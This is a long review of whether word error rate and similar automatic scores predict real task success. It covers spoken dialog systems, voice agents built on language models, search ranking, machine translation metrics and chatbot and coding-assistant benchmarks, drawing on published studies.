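Every system had a higher word error rate (WER) with real callers than in the controlled test, by 5 to 15 points. In the controlled test, systems 3 and 4 had almost the same WER, but system 3 completed far more tasks. With real callers, system 3's WER rose by nearly 15 points, and system 4 overtook it in task completion. Anyone who chose by task completion in the controlled test would therefore have picked the wrong system for the public.

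WER ranked the three systems correctly by their success with real callers, even when it was measured in the controlled test. But with only three systems this would happen by chance one time in six, and systems 3 and 4 were only 0.4 points apart in that test. Within each system, success also fell as WER rose, in much the same way despite large differences in design. A team that wants to use WER for such a service should still measure it on real calls, because the controlled test did not predict the large rise in system 3's error rate.

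Worse recognition may not be the only reason for the lower completion rate. In Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, the same version of Let's Go got far enough to look up an answer in 80.7% of calls from recruits and 67% of calls from the public. The recogniser rejected about as many utterances in both groups, and its confidence scores were similar. Recruits made longer calls, while the public interrupted and asked for help more often. Without full transcripts, Ai and colleagues could not rule out a difference in WER, but recruits also seem to have been more patient.

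### Why errors and failures can rise together

Some calls to the bus line ended without an answer because the bus had arrived. Suppose half of the callers phone from home, with a WER of 20% and a completion rate of 80%. The other half phone from a noisy bus stop, with a WER of 60% and a completion rate of 50%, and their completion rate is lower only because the bus often comes before the system has finished. Completion then falls by 7.5 points for every 10-point rise in WER, about the same as in the Communicator data, even though a perfect recogniser would not help any caller.

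Hard requests can have a similar effect. The Communicator tasks with the worst results in 2000 involved small or remote airports. A recogniser may well struggle with an unusual airport name, but these trips may also have fewer flights to choose from. Callers with unusual speech may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as how familiar they are with automated telephone services.

Faults elsewhere in the system can also cause both recognition errors and task failure. When a Let's Go caller paused in mid-sentence, the system sometimes took the pause for the end of the turn, which led to recognition errors. Raux and colleagues listened to 102 calls and found at least one turn-taking failure in 85% of them. About 10% of the calls broke down mainly because of these failures. In a plot of success against WER, some of these breakdowns would appear to be the recogniser's fault, although a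 better recogniser might not have prevented them.

WER also depends on what the system asks, which complicates comparisons between systems. System 4 in the challenge asked for one detail at a time, and Black and colleagues think this made the answers easier to recognise. Raux and colleagues had tested three opening questions on Let's Go, each in about 1,000 calls. The system could extract nothing from the caller's first utterance in 52.9% of calls that opened with "What can I do for you?" and 32.2% of those that opened with "Which bus number or departure place do you want information for?" Yet completion rates were similar, at 51.5% and 54.9% respectively, and the difference could be due to chance. Callers who failed with the open question could recover because the system switched to the narrower one after two failures.

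A change to the recovery strategies supports the explanation for the Communicator results. Raux and colleagues shortened the system's error messages, dropped unhelpful ones and added specific advice, such as asking the caller to speak louder. The share of failed turns followed by a successful one rose from 19.8% to 24.1%. Completion rose from 49.7% to 55.2%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

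When Williams and Young set the error rate themselves, task completion hardly changed up to a WER of 46%. Their experiment avoided most of these problems, but it used human operators, who may be better at recovering from errors than the automatic systems were. The steady decline in the Communicator and Let's Go data could therefore reflect weaker recovery, shared causes of errors and failures, or both. A company could separate these explanations with an A/B test of two recognisers in an otherwise unchanged system, but none of the studies here did this.

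### Voice agents in 2026

Names and numbers remain difficult for newer recognisers. Together AI's *How speech models fail* reports an average error rate of 39% for street names across 15 recognisers, based on 2,262 utterances from 78 speakers. But these recordings do not show how often a caller would end up in the wrong street.

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, August 2026) examines 242 whole conversations with agents built on large language models, covering retail orders and telecom problems. The recogniser often got names, order numbers, phone numbers, and email and web addresses wrong. Some telecom callers had to repeat their phone number even though they had given it in exactly the format the agent requested, and more of these conversations ended in a transfer to a human agent. Spelling out a name did not always help. Singh and colleagues conclude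 that such errors reduced task completion.

The outcomes were ratings from three annotators, who read each conversation beside an ideal version of it and scored how well it went. They gave low scores for reaching the goal after a recognition error, 0.04 to 0.27 out of 1 for telecom and 0.20 to 0.65 for retail, but they disagreed more about this score than about any other. Singh and colleagues also do not report WER or count the errors of each type, so their study cannot show whether WER predicts completion.

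The callers were probably not customers either. The August study's scoring scheme comes from *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026), a benchmark in which a program plays the customer with a synthetic voice. The scores that language models gave the conversations also match in both papers wherever the August figures allow a check. The August study therefore seems to be a new rating of simulated calls, which makes it weaker evidence about deployed agents than the twenty-year-old calls to the bus line.

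The two papers also differ on how much speech recognition reduced the agents' success. Using LLM judges, Purwar and Choudhary found that retail agents succeeded about three quarters as often by voice as by text, while telecom agents did about equally well both ways. They attribute the retail result to misspelt names and email addresses, which made customers fail the identity check. But in the August study, human annotators rated agents as no less successful by voice than by text in nearly every comparison, including most of those for retail.

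## Tests in which a program, not a person, uses the transcript

In those studies, a program used the transcript and the callers never saw it. This is the main objection to testing a recogniser's score on human readers, and the obvious alternative is to test with the program. A researcher gives the program the correct text of a request, then a recogniser's version, and checks whether the program still does the right thing. This is also much cheaper, because a team can repeat the test for every new recogniser without recruiting anyone.

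Tests of older systems usually checked a list of details extracted from the request. Tests of current systems often check a tool call, which is a command in a fixed format that a language model writes for other software to carry out. For the alarm request, the tool call might be "set_alarm(minutes=15)".

### Counting details instead of words

*Towards Understanding Spontaneous Speech* (Boros, Eckert and colleagues, 1996) compared word accuracy, which is 100% minus the WER, with concept accuracy. Concept accuracy uses the same formula but counts the details a system needs, such as a destination or a date, instead of words. "I want to go to Berlin" has six words but only one such detail.

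| Recogniser's output | Word accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| I wonder go to Berlin | 66.7% | 100% |
| want to go to Bonn | 66.7% | 0% |

The two measures can disagree completely on a single sentence, but they were very closely correlated over 10,114 utterances from calls to a train-timetable system. The study used one recogniser at six settings, which differed in how many candidate word sequences it kept under consideration, and passed each set of transcripts to the same language-understanding component.

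| Word accuracy | 48.8% | 65.7% | 72.9% | 77.5% | 83.0% | 84.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | 46.7% | 61.9% | 68.2% | 73.0% | 78.5% | 79.8% |

Concept accuracy rose by about 0.9 points for each one-point rise in word accuracy. A straight line through the first and last columns would reach 93.6% concept accuracy at perfect recognition, and the component scored 92.8% on correct transcripts.

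The result could hardly be better for WER, but all six sets of transcripts came from one recogniser. Boros and colleagues infer that its errors affected filler words and content words equally. When that is true, counting errors in all words works as well as counting errors in the important ones. Their experiment could not show whether WER is useful for choosing between recognisers that make different kinds of errors.

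### Better understanding from a worse transcript

In *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003) changed the kind of errors and got the opposite result. Speech recognisers at the time combined evidence from the sound with a language model, which estimated how likely each sequence of words was. The standard language model was a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The researchers trained one on 5,798 requests for air-travel information.

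As an alternative to the trigram model, the researchers built a model of what people ask for. It represented a request as a type, such as flights or ground transport, followed by the details expected for that type, each introduced by connecting words such as "from". Ready-made rules listed the valid ways to name a city or a date. The researchers trained this model on about 1,700 requests in which people had marked the type and the details. They trained it to maximize the probability of those marked meanings, whereas the trigram model was trained to maximize the probability of the words.

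Both language models were tested on 469 requests, first with a commercial recogniser and then with one trained on recordings of the same kind as those in the test.

| Recogniser and language model | WER | Wrong type of request | Errors in details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, trigram | 8.2% | 7.9% | 11.6% |
| Commercial, trained for the task | 12.0% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| Specially trained, trigram | 6.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
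| Specially trained, trained for the task | 7.6% | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| Correct transcript | | 2.3% | 5.1% |

The task model made more errors in connecting words because it had to learn them separately for each detail, with few examples for each. It turned "a flight that flies from Memphis to Tacoma" into "a flight the flights from Memphis to Tacoma", making two word errors, but the words still introduced a departure city, so the meaning was unchanged. The trigram model got this request right, but in another it turned "for Alaska airlines" into "for last the airlines" and lost the airline's name. The task model's rules for names made that kind of mistake less likely.

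This result refutes the general rule that a lower WER means better understanding, but it doesn't show how often the rule fails. With the better recogniser, the advantage in identifying details shrank to 0.2 points, and Wang, Acero and Chelba suggest that errors in details follow WER more closely when WER is low. The advantage in identifying the type of request remained, but it amounts to about 14 of the 469 requests, and the researchers report no significance tests.

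The program that interpreted the transcripts used the same model that had guided the recogniser, so the recogniser was in effect tailored to that program. Another component might have had trouble with "the flights from". The method was also impractical at the time. With the task model, the commercial recogniser took 180 times the length of the recording, compared with half its length with the trigram model.

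*Semantic Distance* (2021) later introduced SemDist out of a similar concern, that WER is sometimes a poor indicator of whether software will identify a user's intent and the details of a request. SemDist is one of the metrics that researchers have tested against people's preferences.

### One wrong word at a time

In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (October 2026), Wang, Su and Xiong presented SpeechEvalX, which tests how recognition errors affect tool calls. They used three recognisers to transcribe 594 spoken requests from two public benchmarks, then gave the text to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. For 54 of the requests, the right response was to make no call.

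| Text given to the language model | WER | Correct tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reference transcript | | 82.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 73.2% |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 71.9% |

WER ranked the three recognisers correctly, but this could be luck, because there are only three and neighbouring ones are only 10 and 8 requests apart. The language model got 105 requests wrong even with the reference transcript, while the recognisers caused a net 44 to 62 further failures. A team with these results might gain more from a better language model than from a better recogniser.

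In the second experiment, the researchers introduced errors by hand instead of using a recogniser. They made seven versions of each of 210 requests, with one wrong word per version, and varied only the role of that word. In "Set the temperature to 22", for example, changing "the" to "a" and changing "22" to "32" are both single substitutions, so the two versions have the same WER. Comparing versions of the same request also rules out the explanation that requests with numbers are harder.

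An altered word sometimes turned a wrong call into a right one, so the loss is the number of requests whose call became wrong minus the number whose call became right, divided by 210. For negations it is (58 − 4) / 210 = 25.7%. The last column gives the loss for a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

| Altered word | Harmed | Rescued | Loss in correct calls | Loss with second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
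| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 points | 23.3 points |
| Number, time or date | 51 | 5 | 21.9 points | 19.0 points |
| Name | 40 | 4 | 17.1 points | 15.7 points |
| Word that signals the type of request | 30 | 4 | 12.4 points | 10.5 points |
| Other detail needed for the call | 24 | 4 | 9.5 points | 8.6 points |
| Function word | 8 | 2 | 2.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Other word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 points | 1.0 points |

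This is the clearest evidence so far that errors can have very different consequences even when WER is the same. The losses ranked in the same order for both models, but the confidence intervals for negations and numbers overlap, so the order of those two is uncertain.

The losses for numbers are surprisingly small. Wang, Su and Xiong counted a word as a number only if its value belonged in the tool call, so an error in it should nearly always have produced a wrong call. But if the model got about 82% of these 210 requests right from the correct text, as it did overall, around 120 of those calls were still correct when the number was wrong. No model can guess that "32" should have been "22", so either many of the altered numbers were easier to repair than that or the scoring accepted some wrong values. The researchers don't explain which. Until somebody checks, the order of the losses is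 more reliable than their size.

The researchers also tried to predict which alterations would make a correct call fail. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking by risk. Simple features such as the length of the request and the share of wrong words gave 0.62. Adding two measures of meaning raised this to 0.70, adding whether the altered word mattered to the task raised it to 0.73, and adding the word's exact role raised it to 0.78. A metric for tool calls would therefore benefit from weighting negations, numbers and names separately, in addition to separating important words from unimportant ones.

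Errors by the real recognisers followed a similar pattern. The call was wrong for 20 of the 42 faulty transcripts with an error in a negation (48%), 35 of the 104 with an error in a number (34%) and 19 of the 201 with an error in a function word (9%). Many of these transcripts had several errors, so a wrong call can't be attributed entirely to one word. The most harmful errors were also the rarest, which may help to explain how WER can rank recognisers correctly but be such a poor measure of the risk from any one error.

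The speech in the benchmarks was synthetic, which limits the comparison of recognisers but not the experiment with altered text. That experiment is limited by its requests, which all had to allow all seven alterations. Each one presumably contained a negation, a number and a name, and few everyday requests contain all three. Both language models were small by current standards. A stronger one might correct more of the errors that are noticeable in the transcript, but it would be no more likely to correct a wrong number that is plausible.

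### Why the human weights were so different

The order was nearly reversed when people recalled remarks about photographs. In the revised version of their paper, Mori and colleagues assigned some of the lowest weights to numbers and names. The table shows their weights beside the losses in tool calls. Only the order can be compared, because the two scales are unrelated and the categories match only roughly.

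| Kind of word | Weight from recall, first version | Weight from recall, revision | Loss in correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation (in Japanese, among the auxiliaries) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 25.7 points |
| Number | 0.90 | 0.21 | 21.9 points |
| Name | 0.84 | 0.19 | 17.1 points |
| Verb, or word that signals the type of request | 1.18 | 1.18 | 12.4 points |
| Noun, or other detail | 1.12 | 1.12 | 9.5 points |

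In the tool calls, errors in numbers did about twice as much damage as errors in other details, but the revised weights for numbers were far lower than those for ordinary nouns.

The tasks alone could explain much of this. A reply to the turnip remark needs no exact number, but software that books a table for four has to put a number in its request. People also treat such words as important when something depends on them. The eye doctors who graded transcripts of patients' calls considered a missing "not" a serious error, and listeners asked for clarification much more often when they were taking dictation.

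SpeechEvalX changed one word and observed the result, which is much stronger evidence that the word mattered than the recall weights provide. Those weights depend on how many words people wrote down, right or wrong.

It is still possible that people and programs need different words from a transcript. The two studies can't show whether they do, because each pairs one kind of reader with one kind of task.

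| | Replying to a remark | Carrying out a request |
|---|---|---|
| People | Recall experiment | Not tested |
| Language models | Not tested | SpeechEvalX |

Researchers could fill the top right cell by giving people the 210 altered requests, one version of each per person, and asking them to fill in the same fields as the software. For the bottom left cell, a language model could reply to altered remarks, and graders who knew the originals could judge the replies. People would probably do little better than software with a wrong number, since neither could infer "22" from "32". The task and the method are enough to explain the clash, so it isn't evidence that a metric based on people must be wrong for software. A team building a booking agent should still take its weights from requests rather than small talk, whether people or software read them.

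### Complete calls

SpeechEvalX stops at the first tool call, but an agent in a real call can ask the caller to repeat something. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested whole conversations, with a program playing the caller in a synthetic voice. It tested each of 12 voice agents five times on each of 213 scenarios, such as rebooking a flight. A task counted as complete only if the agent left the database in exactly the right state.

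For the seven agents that were cascades, an LLM judge checked whether the caller's names, dates and codes were transcribed correctly. The share transcribed correctly correlated at 0.93 with the share of tasks completed. With only seven systems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.99, but even the lower end is a fairly strong correlation. Cascades that got less than 70% of these items right completed 37% of their tasks, compared with 60% for the others.

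The cascades differed in more than their recognisers, though. Two used the same recogniser, Nova-3, with different language models and voices, and completed 61% and 47% of their tasks. Bogavelli and colleagues therefore call transcription a candidate bottleneck. They argue that WER does not capture such failures, because one wrong character makes a confirmation code useless but barely changes the score. This is surely true of a single call, but they do not report how well WER itself correlated with task completion. In the DARPA Communicator calls, a version of WER that gave keywords extra weight predicted success no better than plain WER.

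*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) measured word error rate (WER) separately from the errors that cost money. Three agents negotiated freight prices with a simulated trucking company, whose lines were 47 recordings of one speaker. Two agents were cascades with the same recogniser, built with the frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit. The third was GPT-Live, a speech-to-speech model from OpenAI. Each agent's figures come from 77 calls.

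| Agent | WER | Errors in amounts of money |
|---|---|---|
| Pipecat cascade | 6.03% | 13.01% |
| LiveKit cascade | 4.93% | 12.61% |
| GPT-Live | 1.47% | 2.86% |

GPT-Live was the best of the three systems and also had the lowest WER. WER was less useful for comparing the two cascades, because LiveKit's was significantly lower but the two did not differ detectably in amounts.

In one line, the speaker corrects a price from eighteen thousand to eighteen thousand five hundred pesos. The cascades' recogniser usually dropped the word for "five hundred". The sentence still made sense without it, so nothing in the transcript would have prompted the language model to ask for clarification. Of the 12 cascade replies that showed which price the agent had registered, 11 showed 18,000. All seven such replies from GPT-Live showed 18,500. These results come from one line by one speaker, and the study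 did not measure how well the agents negotiated. All of the researchers work for a company that develops automated freight negotiation.

A system can also act wrongly on a word it recognised correctly. In a separate test, the caller said things like "ok" while the agent was still talking, as people do to show that they are listening. The cascades took this as consent and registered a deal in 5 of their 30 calls combined, while GPT-Live did so in none of its 15. WER would not reveal this error, because a transcript does not show that the caller said "ok" while the agent was talking.

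### Scoring an agent that leaves no transcript

GPT-Live's WER of 1.47% may not reflect how accurately the model recognised the speech, because its transcript arrives separately from its reply. The same problem affects other speech-to-speech models. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that its Realtime models take in sound directly, while a separate recogniser transcribes the user's speech. It advises developers to treat that transcript as guidance. A WER computed from it would measure the recogniser's accuracy rather than the Realtime model's.

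One solution is to ignore the transcript and check the final result, as EVA-Bench does. This allows cascades and speech-to-speech models to be compared on the same scale. The best system of each kind completed about 74% of its tasks. When the simulated caller had a French accent, the cascades' completion rate fell by 10 percentage points on average, while no speech-to-speech model became significantly less accurate. The accent came from one synthetic voice, so other features of that voice may explain part of the drop.

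Researchers can't tell from the final result whether a model misheard the caller or misunderstood the task, so they can give it the same task as text and as sound. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) turned existing written benchmarks into synthetic speech, which let them keep the original answers. On 313 tasks from one benchmark, the models they compared scored 1.8 to 4.8 points lower with sound than with text. The models most often failed by putting wrong values in an otherwise reasonable tool call. *Audio2Tool* (2026) makes the equivalent comparison for cascades by replacing Whisper's transcripts with the correct text.

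The gap depends heavily on what the agent has to hear. In *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026), voice agents had to collect values such as phone numbers, email addresses and names of medicines from a simulated caller and store them exactly. A text agent succeeded at all 200 tasks. In ordinary conditions, the voice agents succeeded with 64% of the easy values and 44% of the hard ones. When a task counted only if the agent also succeeded with background noise and with interruptions, the four voice agents' success rates ranged from 14% to 41%. Under this stricter rule, they succeeded at 60% of the tasks with dates but only 2% of those with medicines.

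The agents also had to record each value as they first understood it, which is probably the closest such a model can come to a recogniser's output. Ray and Barres report these first attempts for three agents, which got 42% to 69% of the values wrong. The agents could then read the value back or ask for a spelling, but when they checked a wrong value, they corrected it only 24% to 37% of the time. Instructions that prescribed when to spell, read back and confirm raised the stricter success rates to between 37% and 54%, but lengthened calls by 21 to 28 seconds. A team can therefore measure mishearing and failed repair separately without a transcript. The simulated caller always spelled accurately when asked, so real callers might get worse results.

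A program that reads only transcripts can't reveal failures that depend on information outside the words. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) kept the caller's words the same and changed only the sound, in ways that changed the correct tool call. In one scenario, a caller agrees to have a utility disconnected. In one version, a medical monitor is beeping in the background, so the rules for utilities require the agent to put the disconnection on hold. A transcript with a WER of zero would be identical in both versions.

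When the sound called for protective action, a pipeline that read only a transcript carried out the routine request 58% of the time. The 28 models that received the sound still did so 41% of the time, and they overreacted to 12% of ordinary calls. About 20 volunteers heard the same recordings and chose among the same actions. Every model carried out routine requests in dangerous cases more often than it overreacted in ordinary ones, but the volunteers did not. The volunteers were at a disadvantage because they never saw the written rules, but their instructions also told them that the caller's voice was the key to the right action. Their choices are still useful evidence that listeners can act on information that the transcript leaves out.

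## The same test in search, translation and language-model assistants

By 2000, search researchers were checking their standard scores against how well people performed search tasks. The first experiments with operators who read a speech recogniser's text took place at about the same time. In search, the component is the ranking program, which orders documents for each query, and researchers usually score it without any searchers. They fix a set of documents and queries, have assessors mark the relevant documents for each query, and calculate how close to the top of the list the program ranks those documents.

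A common score is average precision. At each relevant document, precision is the share of documents up to that point that are relevant, and the score is the average of these shares. If a query has three relevant documents and the program ranks them first, third and sixth,

average precision = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72

A relevant document that the program misses adds zero to the sum. Once the assessors have finished, anyone can score a new ranking program with little effort, which is also the attraction of word error rate (WER).

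### Better rankings without clearly better results

Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, first looked for a ranking formula with a large advantage. On 14 older topics, a version of the Okapi formula had an average precision of 0.385, 81% above a simple baseline. They then used the same search page for both formulas and recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students. Each person searched newspaper articles on six new topics, three with each formula. Participants had 20 minutes per topic to find as many different answers as they could, such as countries that import Cuban sugar.

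People found 39% of the known answers with Okapi and 33% with the baseline, a relative improvement of 18.2% that was not statistically significant (p = 0.226). Okapi's average precision on the new topics was only 17.6% higher than the baseline's, so the improvement for users almost exactly matched the improvement in the score. Six topics are too few to support Hersh and colleagues' conclusion that tests with and without users give different results.

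Average precision matched users' results less closely on individual topics. All of the improvement for users came from the topic about Cuban sugar, where average precision rose by 39%. For a topic about falling birth rates, average precision more than quadrupled, from 0.05 to 0.23, but people found no more answers. On two topics Okapi scored worse than the baseline, but users did no worse with it. One possible reason is that the automatic test submits a fixed query once, while people write their own queries and change them when the results look poor.

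In a second experiment, published in 2001, Turpin and Hersh gave 24 people factual questions to answer with two search systems. According to Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, in *The Good and the Bad System*, the systems had average precisions of 0.27 and 0.35, and people did not answer significantly more questions with the better one. But Smith and Kantor report in *User Adaptation* that people using the worse system entered three times as many queries to achieve similar success. The people who browsed news with poor transcripts had also kept up the quality of their answers by working longer.

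*User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks* (Turpin and Scholer, 2006) tested a much wider range of scores. As Al-Maskari and colleagues describe it, 30 people worked on 50 topics with artificial result lists whose average precision ranged from 0.55 to 0.95. Average precision had no significant relationship with the time people took to find one relevant document. When they had five minutes to find as many as possible, they found slightly more with higher-precision lists.

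The way average precision is calculated makes the first result less surprising. If a query has two relevant documents, a list that ranks them first and second scores 1, and a list that ranks them first and twentieth scores (1/1 + 2/20) / 2 = 0.55. Someone who needs only one document finds it at the top of either list. Average precision gives credit for ranking every relevant document highly, which this task did not require.

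### Where better rankings did help

In *When Will Information Retrieval Be “Good Enough”?*, Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005) hired 33 people to find every answer to questions about news stories, such as which US states and territories choose candidates by caucus. Participants had no time limit, and the researchers later excluded six for misunderstanding the task. A search program gave participants a list of promising passages. To produce better lists than any real program could, the researchers corrected randomly chosen errors in the program's output until the list reached a target score. Williams and Young had done the reverse by adding errors to correct transcripts.

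The score was bpref, the average percentage of irrelevant text that ranks below a piece of relevant text. As bpref rose from 50% to 98%, the average time per topic fell from 58 to 40 minutes and the share of answers found rose from 38% to 56%. Dividing these averages gives about 0.7 percentage points of the answers per minute with the worst lists and 1.4 with the best.

The rate at which people found answers rose steeply between a bpref of 50% and 60% and again above 90%, but hardly changed in between. The topics may explain some of this pattern, because all the lists below 80% were for difficult topics and all those above 90% were for easy ones. However, Allan and colleagues found the same trends within each group of topics. In the tourist-information experiment, task completion also changed little over a wide range of error rates, but there it stayed flat all the way to perfect recognition.

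Even with the best lists, people found little more than half of the answers. They had unlimited time but stopped because they thought they had finished, and a better ranking cannot correct that.

Al-Maskari and colleagues report the clearest case of a search metric predicting how well people perform. They took 56 topics and three search engines, and for each topic kept only the engines with the highest and lowest average precision. Their 56 participants had seven minutes per topic to save as many relevant documents as possible, and did not know which kind of engine they had. With the higher-scoring engine, they saved more relevant documents, entered fewer queries and found the first relevant document sooner. The researchers then sorted the topics by the difference in average precision between the two engines and split them into four groups of 14.

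| Difference in score | Average precision, worse and better engine | Relevant documents saved | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.05 and 0.47 | 3.16 and 5.00 | 58% | below 0.01 |
| Second | 0.04 and 0.19 | 2.18 and 4.08 | 87% | 0.01 |
| Third | 0.07 and 0.12 | 1.87 and 2.49 | 33% | 0.05 |
| Smallest | 0.02 and 0.03 | 1.61 and 1.98 | 23% | 0.11 |

This is good evidence that average precision predicts what people find when they have to find a lot in a short time. The effect shrinks as the difference in score shrinks, but it may not disappear. People still saved 23% more documents in the last group, and 14 topics may be too few to rule out chance.

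The design favours the metric because choosing the best and worst engine separately for each topic produces large differences, with overall average scores of 0.20 and 0.05. A company has to choose one engine for all topics, and the three engines' scores were closer together, at 0.09, 0.12 and 0.16 on the searches each one handled.

At the same conference in 2008, Smith and Kantor presented an apparently opposite result. They secretly gave some of their 36 participants bad Google results. One group's lists started at about the 300th result, and another's usually started there but sometimes higher up. Participants had no time limit, and whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones would win $40. Both groups found about as many good sources as people with normal results, in about the same time.

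They managed this by searching differently. People in both groups were more likely to spot a good source when one appeared, and those with consistently bad lists also entered more queries per minute. The other group did not enter queries any faster, perhaps because its lists offered more variety. The poor ranking still had some effect on people with consistently bad lists, because a larger share of the sources they chose were bad.

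The experiment also gives only weak evidence that they were equally successful. The group with consistently bad lists found 0.60 fewer good sources per search than the control group, with a standard error of 0.41, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.4 sources to a gain of 0.2. The average search in the experiment produced only 1.7 good sources, so the data are compatible with both no loss and the loss of most of them.

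### Translation: programs first, people seldom

A machine translation, like a transcript, can be the input to another component. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Chinese speaker who asks whether Cambridge has any good Jamaican food. The translation program produces "Does Cambridge have a good meal in Jamaica?", and the restaurant service searches in Jamaica.

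The researchers tested whether nine metrics could detect translations that cause such failures, across 39 language pairs. Programs rather than people carried out all three later tasks. The researchers kept only the examples that a program handled correctly in the language it was trained on, then gave it the same example translated from another language. If the program now failed, the translation had caused the failure.

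Each metric had to sort the translations into good and bad, using the cut-off score that had worked best on separate data. To measure how well this matched the later successes and failures, the researchers used the Matthews correlation. With TP for bad translations correctly flagged, FP for good ones wrongly flagged, TN for good ones correctly passed and FN for bad ones missed, it is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

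It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guessing.

| Later task | BLEU | Best single metric |
|---|---|---|
| Turning questions about flights into database queries | 0.18 | 0.23 (chrF) |
| Finding the answer to a question in a paragraph | 0.12 | 0.14 (COMET-DA) |
| Keeping track of what a customer wants | 0.08 | 0.26 (UniTE) |

BLEU and chrF count the sequences of words or characters that a translation shares with a reference translation. COMET-DA and UniTE are neural networks trained on people's ratings of translations. That training seems to have helped considerably with tracking a customer's wishes but hardly at all with the other two tasks, so a metric trained on human ratings does not necessarily measure how well a translation will work as input to a program.

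An invented example shows how weak even the best of these values is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 translations cause a failure, and a metric flags 100 of those along with 170 of the 800 harmless ones. Then

MCC = (100 × 630 − 170 × 100) / √(270 × 200 × 800 × 730) = 0.26

This metric misses half of the failures, and nearly two thirds of its warnings are false alarms. A service could not use it to decide which customers to ask for clarification.

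The result applies to single sentences. In the DARPA Communicator calls, a low correlation across single calls was compatible with a strong effect of WER on average success. Likewise, a translation metric could be good at choosing between two translation programs even if it is useless for spotting one bad sentence. This experiment does not test that possibility.

People would probably have failed on different sentences from the programs. A waiter who read the question about a meal in Jamaica would suspect a mistake and ask, but the software did not. *Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires* (2018) describes the direct way to find out, which is to compare people doing a job with a raw machine translation to people doing it with a professional one. Castilho and colleagues did this in 2014 with instructions for installing software. The 2018 paper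 calls such tests straightforward but costly, and notes that some texts, such as news and literature, have no obvious task to test. The official comparisons of translation programs have relied on ratings and rankings instead.

Comparing raw machine translation with professional translation shows whether the raw output is good enough for the job. But validating a metric would require people to work from several machine translations with different scores. The Latin square design with four transcripts would suit this well, with translations in place of transcripts.

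### Exam questions with and without a person

A language model used as an assistant is also a component, because the result depends on what the user asks and does with the answer. Developers often report its score on a benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The test gives the model the full question and all the options, but real users seldom provide such complete information.

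For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited 650 people online to answer MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and received ten cents for each correct answer. The researchers also asked each model all 396 questions directly, 50 times each.

The stronger model led the weaker one by 25 percentage points when the models worked alone, by 9 points when people used them from the start, and by 5 points when people had first tried the question themselves. The benchmark therefore ranked the models correctly but greatly overstated the difference between them for users. Chang and colleagues point out that this could change which model to choose, since a small model that runs on the user's own device may be good enough if people using it get only a few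 more answers wrong.

For single questions, the model's accuracy when working alone correlated at about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. The researchers calculated that if the two accuracies had really been the same, noise would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94, so noise explains little of the shortfall.

The way the researchers questioned the models also affected how closely the models' scores matched those of people using a chatbot. With a common method that makes the model reply with a single letter, the scores differed by 21 points on average across the five groups of questions and two models. The difference was 10 points when the researchers let the model answer in its own way, which is slightly closer to real use, and had another model pick out the final choice. This change required no new participants.

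To see where the rest of the difference came from, the researchers had GPT-4o classify the conversations. Only 34% went as the benchmark assumes, with the person passing on the question almost unchanged and submitting the model's answer. The researchers also looked at conversations in which people got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. In just 36% of these, the model gave the right answer and the person failed to use it. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the person had asked something slightly different or left out a number.

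On questions that a model almost always got wrong alone, some people using it still reached the right answer. In nearly half of these cases, how they asked had led the model to the right answer, and in others they recognized the model's mistake, which happened more often with Llama. Overall, people using GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57% of the questions and better on 15%. For Llama, the figures were 39% and 44%.

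### Programmers and their assistants

Programmers can test an assistant's code by running it, which should make mistakes easier to catch. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to finish as many short coding tasks as they could. One group had no help. The others had a language model that either completed their code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The model had no access to the task, so people had to explain what they wanted.

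The researchers compared people's speed when using each model with that model's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of small programming problems. In the chat groups, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% better than CodeLlama-7b, and people worked 22.8% faster with it. GPT-3.5 scored 85% better than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only 8.3% faster with GPT-3.5. People's speed did not differ significantly between GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o.

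Mozannar and colleagues suggest that beyond some point, further gains on a benchmark may not help people. Their data fit this idea but don't establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the first improvement in speed runs from 2.8% to 38.7%, and the interval for the second runs from −11.2% to 24.6%. Each group had only about 25 to 35 people, and the intervals overlap so much that the second improvement could be the larger one. The researchers also added the GPT-4o group later instead of assigning people to it at random with the others.

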